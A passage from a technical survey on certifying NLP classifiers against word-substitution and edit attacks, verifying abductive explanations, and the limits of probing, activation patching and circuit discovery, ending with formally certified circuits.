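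| $K$ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Smoothed BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB against an attacker who could change every word. Ordinary BERT was 91% accurate on unaltered reviews, but a known attack reduced this to 20.1%. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an engineer who certifies it and then deploys ordinary BERT has no guarantee.

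*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, and claims a 7.2-point lead over the runner-up on IMDB. Ye and colleagues had already reported 87.35% on IMDB, so the two papers must have measured certified accuracy under different conditions, and their figures don't show which method is better.

The proof is also partly statistical, because nobody can compute $g$ exactly. The method estimates it from samples and uses a confidence bound. At a significance level of 1%, the procedure wrongly certifies a text that isn't robust at most 1% of the time. In a test set of 2,000 texts, up to 20 false certificates would be unsurprising. This probability comes from the random sampling and doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success. A correct certificate covers every permitted substitution.

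### Insertions and deletions

*CERT-ED* (2024) covers added and missing words, which synonym lists don't. It smooths by randomly deleting each token with probability $p$, and fine-tunes the encoder on the shortened texts. The certificate uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

Random deletion limits how much substitutions can change the label probabilities. If an attacker replaces $r$ tokens, deletion removes all of them with probability $p^r$, leaving the same text that it would have left from the original. Each label's probability can therefore change by at most $1-p^r$. Suppose the right label wins on 99% of the shortened texts. With $p=0.9$, it keeps a majority after any six substitutions, because $0.99-(1-0.9^6)\approx0.52$, but with $p=0.5$ the method cannot certify even one. Useful certificates therefore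 require an encoder that still classifies accurately when most of the text is missing.

Long texts tolerate more deletion than short ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with length, so texts longer than average keep roughly the same number of tokens. If a 1,000-token text keeps only 10 tokens on average and the model still predicts the right label 99% of the time, the calculation above certifies 66 substitutions. On four tasks, including spam detection, *AdaptDel* increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average over earlier methods, while accuracy fell by at most 2%. The base model was RoBERTa, an encoder like BERT. Each prediction took 1,000 runs of the model and each certificate took 4,000.

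*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models used as classifiers, using 1,000 variants of each text. As printed, its definition of certified accuracy counts every text whose certified radius is large enough, without mentioning the correct label. Huang and colleagues set the radius of a misclassified text to zero. Readers need to check which convention a paper follows before comparing percentages.

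Edit distance measures changes in wording, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a proxy for similarity of meaning. "The film is good" and "the film is not good" differ by one inserted word. If a sentiment classifier labels the first sentence correctly with a certified radius of 1, the certificate proves that it gives the second sentence the same label, which is wrong.

### Rules over whole texts

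The key-value rule from the first section applies to every text, however far it is from any given example:

$$f(w)=1\ \Rightarrow\ \text{for every } i:\ \text{if } w_i \text{ is a key, then } w_{i+1} \text{ exists and is a value.}$$

A violation can occur in any text, including one unlike any the engineer has seen. Local certificates cannot practically cover all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about $3.5\times10^{89}$ texts of exactly 20 tokens. If each substitution certificate covers 95 trillion of them, covering them all would take at least $10^{75}$ certificates.

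With a vocabulary this large, exhaustive testing is practical only for very short texts. At 1,000 texts per second, testing all two-token texts takes about ten days, and testing all three-token texts takes about 850 years. More efficient methods still face the worst cases that Sälzer and colleagues found for texts of limited length and Bergsträßer and colleagues found for texts of unlimited length.

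Researchers have therefore checked only encoders that are small or specially built. Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* includes a hand-built two-layer encoder that accepts exactly the well-formed strings of brackets. The first layer tests whether any prefix has more closing than opening brackets and whether the totals match, and the second combines the results. A short argument shows that the encoder is correct for strings of every length, but only because a person chose the weights for this purpose.

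*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) checks rules about complete inputs on trained transformers designed so that researchers can extract a program from them. For sorting, the output must contain the same tokens as the input, in ascending order. For brackets, the model must label every prefix correctly and keep reporting an error after an illegal closing bracket. Either the solver Z3 searches for a violation at one input length at a time, or the researchers run every legal input. A rule that holds at one length may not hold at the next.

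In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) checked whether parts of decoder-only models chose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. The smaller model had about 8,000 parameters and was checked on 128 inputs per task. Somani also verified a modified model at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on 1,280 fixed prompts and recorded a counterexample from outside that set. Testing every input can settle a yes-or-no claim about so few inputs, but claims that also involve continuous changes to the model's internal numbers require a solver.

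A weaker claim is that a certain share of inputs satisfies a rule. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) computes such shares for models that generate manufacturing steps. It turns each token-by-token generation into a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities, and checks the chain against a formula. An encoder gives its answer in one pass, so it needs no chain. An engineer who can list the relevant inputs can compute the exact share by running the encoder once on each, but the result doesn't cover inputs missing from the list.

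### Properties that nobody can write down

To verify that an encoder detects toxicity, an engineer would need a formula $\varphi(w)$ that is true exactly when $w$ is toxic. Nobody has such a formula, and a program that computed it could detect toxicity itself, leaving little need for the encoder.

Replacing toxicity with a list of offensive words makes the claim precise but changes it. A verifier could then try to prove that the encoder flags every text containing a listed word. An encoder that satisfies this rule also flags a news report that quotes a listed insult to condemn it, and the rule doesn't cover politely worded threats. A proof that the encoder satisfies the rule can therefore be sound even though the rule is the wrong specification for toxicity.

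Some parts of a vague requirement can be written as usable formulas. For example, an engineer can require that the label stay the same when only protected words, such as people's names, change. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny et al., 2021) calls a decision biased if such a change can alter it. The paper's verifier found biased decisions in a small film-review classifier, including one on a review that named the actress Salma Hayek.

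That test let the embedding of each name move inside a box around its 375 nearest words. Many of those words may not be names, and much of the box corresponds to no word. The result shows that the decision depends on the embeddings at those positions, but it doesn't prove that replacing one actress's name with another's would change the label. Substituting only names from a list would test that directly.

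### Finding an abductive explanation

In the spam example from the first section, an abductive explanation was a set of words that forces the label. More generally, let $\Omega$ be the set of changes that the specification allows. A set $E$ of words explains the prediction for $x$ if

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x'\in\Omega \text{ with } x'_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in E.$$

The whole text is always an explanation, but a useless one. *FAME* calls an explanation minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features.

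The standard algorithm frees one word at a time and uses a verifier after each step to check whether the label still holds for all permitted changes to the free words. If the verifier cannot prove this, the algorithm fixes the word again. With an exact verifier, one pass is enough.

A simplified classifier adds up a score for each word in a review and labels the review positive if the total is above 0. The five-word review "funny, warm and brilliantly acted" has a total of 3.5. Replacing a word with its worst permitted alternative lowers the total by 2 for "funny", 1 for "warm" and 3 for "brilliantly". The other two words have no effect. In the table, the loose verifier's lower bound is 0.4 too low for each free word, and each verifier continues from its own earlier results.

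| Word freed | Exact minimum | Exact verifier | Loose lower bound | Loose verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 1.5 | stays free | 1.1 | stays free |
| warm | 0.5 | stays free | −0.3 | unknown, fixed again |
| and | 0.5 | stays free | 0.7 | stays free |
| brilliantly | −2.5 | fixed again | −2.7 | unknown, fixed again |
| acted | 0.5 | stays free | 0.3 | stays free |

The exact verifier gives "brilliantly" as the explanation, while the loose one gives "warm" and "brilliantly". The longer explanation is still valid, because a sound proof covers every change to the three free words. It isn't minimal, because "warm" could also have been free. An "unknown" result can therefore make an explanation longer than necessary without making it invalid.

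The explanation also depends on the order in which the verifier tests the words. If the exact verifier works from right to left, it frees "brilliantly" before it reaches "warm" and "funny", and the explanation becomes "funny" and "warm". Neither word can be dropped, so the explanation is minimal, but it isn't minimum because a smaller one exists.

To find a minimum explanation, La Malfa and colleagues collect counterexamples. Changing "funny" and "brilliantly" together makes the label negative, as does changing "warm" and "brilliantly", so every explanation must contain at least one word from each pair. The smallest such set is "brilliantly" alone. The verifier confirms that it is sufficient, and the search ends. On real models, this search was often difficult to finish, so the researchers added attacks that change only a few words, which yield more informative counterexamples. Their second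 algorithm, a form of branch and bound, takes exponential time in the worst case.

### The cost of a guarantee

Freeing words one at a time takes one verifier call per word. If each call took five minutes, which was the time limit in the GenBaB tests on small vision transformers, a 100-word text would take more than eight hours.

Checking words separately and then freeing all that pass would be faster but unsound. In the example, the label stays the same after any change to "funny" alone or to "brilliantly" alone, but not after every change to both. *FAME* avoids this error by using CROWN's linear bounds, which give each feature a maximum contribution to the worst-case change. If a group's maximum contributions add up to less than the margin, the whole group can be freed at once. Choosing the largest such group is a knapsack problem (packing as many items as possible within a weight limit).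 For the review, the limit is 3.5 and the largest group contains every word except "brilliantly".

*FAME* then estimates how much longer than necessary its explanation may be. It uses an attack to try to change the label by freeing one more feature. If the attack succeeds, that feature has to stay. If it fails, the feature might be superfluous, and an exact solver can check whether it is. For the loose verifier's result above, the attack succeeds for "brilliantly" and fails for "warm", so at most one word is superfluous.

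Methods without a verifier are much faster but often wrong about sufficiency. Anchors, a popular explanation tool, searches for words that usually preserve the label when it replaces the others with sampled ones. The estimated probability that the label stays the same is called precision. La Malfa and colleagues checked Anchors' explanations on short film reviews and tweets.

| Network and data | Average precision | Explanations that a verifier confirmed |
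|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The verifier let each free word move anywhere in a box around its 15 or 25 nearest words, so some failures may occur only at points that don't match any word. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports a similar gap. At most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and another sampling method were sufficient.

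The permitted changes also determine whether an explanation is informative. With a ball of radius 0.1 around each embedding, the smallest explanation of one ten-word review was the entire review. In their main experiments, La Malfa and colleagues used boxes around neighbouring words, because the number of neighbours was easier to interpret and tune than a radius, and because verification was faster. Many of the explanations were short and sensible. One helped to diagnose why the model had labelled a review negative although it called the film "not nearly as dreadful as expected". It showed that the model relied on the negative words without recognising the double negation.

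None of this work has yet produced verified explanations for BERT. La Malfa and colleagues used fully connected and convolutional networks on texts of up to 100 words, and the largest model in *FAME* is a ResNet, a convolutional image classifier. To verify that two words explain an encoder's label for a 20-word sentence, one must certify that the label stays the same while the other 18 positions vary. Shi and colleagues varied at most two positions in their experiments. DeepT has certified labels while every position varies among synonyms, so verified explanations should be feasible for small encoders with short lists of permitted words.

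## What probing, patching and circuit analysis can establish

Researchers try to find out how a larger model such as BERT arrives at a label by reading its internal values, or by changing them and observing the effect on the output.

| Method | What it measures | Claim it can support | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | the weight a head gives each position | the head gathers information from these positions | an input on which the weight goes elsewhere |
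| Feature attribution | how strongly the score reacts to each word, often using gradients | these words matter most for this prediction | changing them hardly moves the score |
| Probe | whether a small classifier can predict a property from internal vectors | the vectors contain information about the property | the probe fails on new inputs |
| Activation patching | the change in output when one internal value comes from another run | the component contributes to the difference between the two runs | the output stays the same |
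| Circuit discovery | whether a few components reproduce a behaviour without the rest | these components are enough | an input on which circuit and model disagree |
| Causal abstraction | whether swaps inside the model act like swaps inside a candidate algorithm | the model carries out this algorithm | a swap with different effects |

These methods need only a model's weights and activations, so they work on both encoders and decoders. However, most of the circuit evidence below comes from decoders such as GPT-2.

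### Reading internal numbers

The toy encoder's head attends to the first token, but its attention maps on two-token inputs suggest that it attends to the previous token. Distinguishing the two behaviors requires longer inputs.

Attention maps are still a good source of hypotheses. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer decoder to decide whether a logical formula has a solution. Each formula had ten clauses, and each clause joined two literals (variables or their negations) with "or". In the first layer, the second literal of each clause attended mainly to itself and the first, which suggested that this layer groups the symbols into clauses. The second layer's maps did not show what the model did with the clauses, so the researchers had to study individual neurons.

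Gradients describe very small changes. The toy's score on KV is 1.52, and its gradient predicts that replacing the K with a V will lower the score by 3.52. The actual drop is 2.52, because the ReLU switches off partway through the change.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a probe's expressive power determines the level at which it interprets a model. A linear probe finds only what a weighted sum can read off, while a more powerful one may compute the property on its own. Even a perfect linear probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. After the toy's only layer, the second coordinate at the last position still holds the position number, so a probe can read the input's length from it without error, even though the final score doesn't depend on that coordinate.

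### Changing internal numbers

Patching tests use directly. The toy's head outputs 0.76 on KV. An experimenter can rerun the encoder on KV with a different number in its place:

| Value put in place of the head's output | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 (unchanged) | 1.52 | accept |
| −1, the output on VV | −1.00 | reject |
| 0, also the average over all two-token inputs | 0.00 | accept, just |
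| 1, the output on KK | 2.00 | accept |

Whether the encoder "needs" this head to accept KV therefore depends on the replacement value. Each experiment answers a question about one particular change.

To test a circuit claim, we remove everything outside a chosen set of components. If the toy keeps its head but loses its feed-forward network, the score on KV is 0.76, half the original, so the circuit's faithfulness on this input is 50% by score. But the circuit gives the same label as the full encoder on every input, whatever the length, because the feed-forward network only doubles positive scores and leaves the others unchanged. Both the circuit and the full encoder break the key-value rule by accepting KKV, so faithfulness alone does not show whether a specification holds.

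Causal abstraction starts from a candidate algorithm, such as "accept if the previous token is K and the last token is V". The experimenter sets one of the algorithm's variables to its value on another input and makes the matching swap inside the encoder. For example, replacing the head's output on KV with its output on VK makes the encoder reject, with a score of −0.76, and the algorithm also rejects after the matching change. The encoder agrees with the algorithm on all 16 pairs of two-token inputs, but it also agrees on all 16 with a rival algorithm that checks the *first* token instead of the previous one. On the longer input VKV, the previous-token algorithm accepts, while the rival and the encoder reject. The method can also only test algorithms that somebody has already written down, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* points out.

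### What a sample can prove

Testing a sample can refute a claim about all inputs but not prove it. What a sample can support is a claim about a rate. Suppose a claim fails on a share $p$ of some distribution of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent draws contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.1\%$ and $n=3{,}000$ this is

$$0.999^{3000}\approx0.0497.$$

If 3,000 independent samples contain no failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For $n$ samples with no failure, the upper bound is about $3/n$. Palumbo and colleagues report such bounds. Their account of the first layer matched the model on every test formula, and the resulting bound on the error rate was 0.0000374, which corresponds to a sample of about 80,000 formulas.

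This bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples. Palumbo and colleagues used random formulas, half of them with a solution, and the error rate could be much higher on a different mixture. The bound also gives no protection against an adversary, who chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random and needs only one that fails. For example, a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million two-token texts. A classifier that fails on 0.05% of them, or 450,000 texts, has a 22% chance of making no errors on 3,000 texts drawn at random.

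Sampling is unnecessary when the set of inputs is small enough to test in full. Palumbo and colleagues also examined a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113 and bounded one of its error rates at 0.000335. There are $113^2=12{,}769$ possible inputs, so testing all of them would give an exact count instead of a bound.

### Scores that depend on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that go into every faithfulness score, including whether to replace a component's whole output or only its connection to one later component, which value to substitute, and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies each made a different combination of these choices.

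Their main case is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". They measure faithfulness as how much higher the circuit scores "Mary" than "John", as a percentage of the same gap in the full model. The circuit's discoverers had measured 87%. Replacing connections instead of whole outputs raised the figure substantially, and replacing values at every token position lowered it. Some combinations of these choices gave more than 100% and others less than 0%. The version closest to the discoverers' hypothesis had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's gap was typically larger than the full model's.

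Even the order of averaging matters. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 98%, while averaging the percentages for the two prompts gives 538%. On GPT-2, some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide prompts on which the circuit explains nothing. Miller and colleagues encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

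Automatic circuit discovery adds another source of variation. Patching every connection separately takes too long in a large model, so common tools estimate each effect from gradients. These estimates can be as inaccurate as the one in the toy example above. A refinement averages the gradient along the path between the original and patched values, and with enough steps it gives the correct effect in the toy example.

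Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested such tools on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters each, all decoders. They redrew each dataset 100 times from its own examples and searched for a circuit each time. On average, only 56% of the connections found in either of two circuits appeared in both. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 80%.

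Changing the tool's settings could have a larger effect. On a task where Llama must name a year later than the one in the prompt, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. Their overlap was 0.086, which works out to three shared connections. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs.

Some of this instability may only reflect bad circuits. On the other two tasks, every Llama circuit in the comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so these circuits explained little of the model's behavior. But when the researchers computed exact effects in GPT-2, a connection's importance still varied between inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean, so the shortcuts don't account for all of the variation. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if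 the average overlap under redrawing exceeds 80%.

### Several explanations for one network

More data and better estimates might not lead to a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied fully connected networks, not transformers, that were small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

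The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The researchers also chose two algorithms and searched the network for them. They found both, in a total of 159 places, with perfect scores under causal abstraction.

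Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, even though the search covered only part of the possibilities. Training one network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently but think anyone who claims they do should demonstrate it.

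They also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation needs only to predict a model's behaviour or help control it. If many explanations do this equally well, an engineer can use any of them. That seems right for inputs like those already tested, but explanations that agree on those inputs can make different predictions on others, as the first-token and previous-token accounts of the toy model do on inputs of length three. Someone who wants a guarantee for all inputs has to know which account is true.

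In encoders too, accuracy alone does not identify the algorithm a model uses. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built bidirectional transformers that use one of six algorithms to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 different models for each algorithm, and every model was at least 96% accurate.

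Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without having to name the algorithm. The test makes variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit. It then checks whether the internal vectors of the two models are as similar as those of two variants of the same model. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, and sorting against counting scored 0.01. For models that nobody built by hand, the test needs a circuit to start from, so a badly chosen circuit could make the result misleading.

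### How hard it is to find a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked which questions about circuits an efficient algorithm could answer. They treated each neuron as a component. A circuit is "sufficient" if it produces the model's output on its own, and a set of neurons is "necessary" if it overlaps with every sufficient circuit.

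| Question | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most $k$ neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most $k$ neurons, or fixing their values, change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most $k$ neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a necessary set of at most $k$ neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
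| Does the output survive the loss of any $k$ neurons from a set $H$? | hard in general, feasible if $H$ is small | hard in general, feasible if $H$ and the number of input units are small |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot lose | polynomial time | open |
| Find a set of neurons to patch and one it cannot lose | polynomial time | open |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | polynomial time | not settled |

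The class Σ₂ᵖ covers questions of the form "is there a circuit that works for all inputs?" Theorists believe it is larger than NP, because even checking a proposed circuit on all inputs is a verification problem. A circuit that passes on a dataset can fail outside it, and finding one that never fails is harder.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding small sufficient circuits is hard even in shallow networks, and they rule out several kinds of approximation too. The proofs concern fully connected networks. Transformers contain such networks, so the results also bear on neuron-level searches in encoders.

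The first question becomes tractable if the circuit need not be the smallest. The procedure starts with the whole network and removes neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and the neuron whose removal caused the change is necessary to it. (This assumes that the output changes at some point.) The circuit may still contain many superfluous neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that when a popular automatic tool, which also removes one component at a time, succeeds, it does so because it solves this easier problem.

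Like the verification results, these are worst-case results, and trained networks could be easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experiments so far are evidence against it.

### Testing an interpretation against criteria

If many explanations can fit, researchers need to say in advance what would count as a good one. Palumbo and colleagues treat an interpretation as a small program with one step for each part of the model, plus translations from the model's vectors to the program's symbols and back. The interpretation has to pass four tests, each with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on random inputs:

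- After each step, the program's symbols match the model's translated vectors when the program has run from the start.
- They also match when the program runs only the latest step, starting from the model's own vectors.
- The model's output stays the same if the program replaces all parts up to that point.
- The output also stays the same if the program replaces only one part.

Errors can accumulate across steps, so testing each step separately is not enough. If ten steps each fail on 5% of inputs, up to 50% of inputs could cause at least one step to fail.

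For the formula-checking decoder, the proposed program first lists the clauses and then tries the 32 possible assignments of true and false to the five variables. Each of 34 neurons tests for some combination of these assignments, and if any neuron fires, the program classifies the formula as solvable. The researchers compared two descriptions of these neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and fires if any of them solves the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less likely to fire. The table gives upper bounds on the error rates.

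| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Program and model disagree about which neurons fire | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Model's answer changes when the program replaces everything up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

A test that looked only at the final answer would favour the simple lists, although they describe the neurons less accurately.

Results under these criteria still depend partly on the analyst's choices. The first step matched perfectly when the order of the two literals in a clause didn't count, but the bound rose to 84.9% when it did. In the model that adds modulo 113, one way of grouping internal values gave a perfect match, but rounding them to one decimal place raised the bound to 100%. Palumbo and colleagues regard their tests as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

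Circuit-discovery tools also need testing, which is easier when the correct circuit is known in advance. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers, so in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* they use transformers made from known programs. A compiler turns a program into weights, and training then produces a more natural-looking model with the same circuit. On 16 such cases, their two tools achieved median scores of 0.946 and 0.950, where 1 means that every connection in the circuit ranks above every connection outside it.

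Knowing a model's program does not fully determine its circuit, because the circuit also depends on how connections are tested. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled model that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only position numbers, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if its value is replaced with zero, which destroys that information, but not if it is replaced with the value from another input, which changes nothing. Earlier researchers had graded three discovery tools against the circuit defined by zero replacement, although the tools used or approximated replacement with values from another input. The tools found the circuit perfectly when all three worked on connections and were graded against the circuit defined by that second kind of replacement.

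### What verifiers cannot do

The empirical methods are still needed because they have been applied to much larger models than formal verification has. Sun and Toneva compared language models with up to 2.9 billion parameters, while the larger transformer in the 2026 verification competition has about 76,000. For most deployed models, the empirical methods provide the only available evidence about what happens inside, despite their known weaknesses.

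A verifier also checks only the property it is given. An engineer who tested the toy model on two-token inputs might never think to ask about the first token. The attention map for a single three-token input shows where the head attends, which suggests trying KKV, the input that breaks the key-value rule.

The same map suggests a better specification, that the toy accepts exactly the texts that begin with K and end with V, and this one can be proved. In any text of two or more tokens, the head at the last position gives the first token at least 88% of the weight, so its output is positive if the first token is K and negative if it is V. The final score has the same sign as the head's output if the last token is V, and is always negative if the last token is K. The toy also rejects both one-token texts, so the claim holds for texts of every length.

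## Circuits that come with a proof

The toy encoder accepts exactly the texts that begin with K and end with V. The proof of this covers every length in a few sentences because it starts from an account of what the attention head does. Such accounts are usually incomplete for trained networks, but researchers have still combined interpretation with proof. Some certify that a circuit agrees with its network throughout a region, some rebuild a model so that a solver can check a circuit in it, and others use an explanation to shorten a proof about the whole model.

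### Stacking a circuit on its network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with a network $G$ and a circuit $C$ inside it. Everything outside the circuit, written $\overline C$, has fixed values $\alpha$, for example zero. The circuit is input-robust if its outputs stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the network's outputs on every input in a region $\mathcal Z$:

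$$\lVert f_C(z\mid\overline C=\alpha)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in\mathcal Z.$$

A verifier normally takes one network, so the researchers combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one. They feed both parts the same input and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than $\delta$.

The previous section's toy circuit, which keeps the head and drops the feed-forward network, scores 0.76 less than the full encoder on the sample input KV, so the two agree within a tolerance of 0.8. But if the first coordinate of each token can move by 0.1, the difference can reach 0.94, so the circuit fails for some inputs near KV.

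A second guarantee, patching robustness, keeps the circuit's input fixed and lets the components outside the circuit take any values they would take on some input in the region. The researchers again stack the two networks, but with separate inputs. The full network reads an input from the region, and the circuit uses the resulting internal values for the components it leaves out.

What this proves depends heavily on the region. A certified circuit may leave out an important component simply because that component hardly changes within a small region. The toy circuit that drops the head and keeps the feed-forward network passes with a tolerance of 0.2 when the first coordinates move by at most 0.1, although the encoder's decisions depend on the head. In that region the head's output stays between 0.66 and 0.86, so the score on KV stays within 0.2 of the correct 1.52. If the region also contained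 the text VV, the head's output could be −1 and the circuit would reject KV.

### Four kinds of minimality

The whole network always agrees with itself, so certified agreement is informative only if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "small", using a network with two binary inputs and six components:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

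The network combines all six components with XOR (written $\oplus$), the duplicates cancel, and the output is $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs.

| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component is indispensable | all six components |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
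| Subset-minimal | no smaller circuit inside it is faithful | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit in the network is smaller | $v_1$ |

In the locally minimal example, $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other. Removing one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which is faithful. (The paper illustrates quasi-minimality with $v_1$ to $v_5$, a circuit that is also locally minimal.)

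Adolfi and colleagues showed that quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. A binary search needs only about $\log n$ faithfulness checks, where $n$ is the number of components. A greedy search tries removing each component once and leaves it out if the rest is still faithful. In the XOR example, the greedy search removes $v_6$ and stops with five components, whatever order it follows, although one would be enough.

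The search gets stuck because faithfulness in this example is not monotonic. A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Here $v_1$ alone is faithful, but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together are not.

If the test is monotonic, the greedy search always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one. Then some component $i$ of the final circuit would lie outside the smaller one. When the search tried to remove $i$, the remaining components included the smaller circuit, so they were faithful by monotonicity. The search would therefore have removed $i$, which contradicts $i$ being in the final circuit.

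Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both input and patching robustness gives a monotonic test under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and if some components take their values from one input and the rest from another, those values must occur together on some input in the patching region. The second condition fails if two neurons always have equal values that vary with the input, because taking their values from different inputs could make them differ. Activations in trained networks tend to vary together, so the guarantee of subset-minimality may often not apply.

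To approach a cardinally minimal circuit, the researchers collect blocking sets, groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest set containing a component from every group is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. La Malfa and colleagues used the same idea to find minimum explanations. In some experiments, the greedy circuit was the same size as the bound. If the test is monotonic, this proves that no smaller circuit is faithful.

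### Certified circuits in image classifiers

The experiments used the verifier α,β-CROWN on image classifiers from verification benchmarks, none of which was a transformer. The components were neurons in the MNIST classifiers and convolutional filters in the others. For each of 100 batches of images, the researchers ran the greedy search twice, once testing each removal on sample inputs and once using the verifier to seek a proof over the region.

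| Dataset | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that agree throughout the region | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 180 |

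All the certified circuits agree throughout the region because the search removes a component only after a proof. They are only 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones. Their main drawback is the time they take to find, which on CIFAR-10 was about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a quarter of a second.

The results for patching were similar. When the researchers set the components outside the circuit to zero during the search, 38% to 58% of the resulting circuits were robust to other patched values. When they used average values instead, 33% to 63% were robust. The certified circuits were about the same size, and on MNIST they were slightly smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 and 19.2 for the other two methods. The certified search took between 3 and 90 minutes.

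### A circuit built to be verified

Somani aims at stronger claims about what a circuit computes, on a fixed set $D$ of prompts. The circuit only has to choose between a few candidate tokens, such as a single and a double quotation mark. The July 2026 revision of the preprint defines four properties:

- **Equivalence:** on every prompt in $D$, the circuit makes the same choice as a short symbolic program.
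- **Invariance:** prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same choice.
- **Edge necessity:** for every connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which deleting that connection changes the choice.
- **Robustness:** the choice survives every small change to the final vector, from which the model computes its output.

If "faithful" means agreeing with the program on all of $D$, equivalence and edge necessity together make the circuit locally minimal. Somani does not claim it is the smallest possible circuit.

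Robustness has a simple formula if no normalisation follows the final vector $r$. The score of token $t$ is then $u_t\cdot r+b_t$, where $u_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed weights. Let $m_{y,t}$ be the lead of the chosen token $y$ over a rival $t$. If every coordinate of $r$ can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the lead can shrink by $\varepsilon\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1$ and no more. The choice is therefore safe for every change smaller than

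$$\rho=\min_{t\ne y}\frac{m_{y,t}}{\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1}.$$

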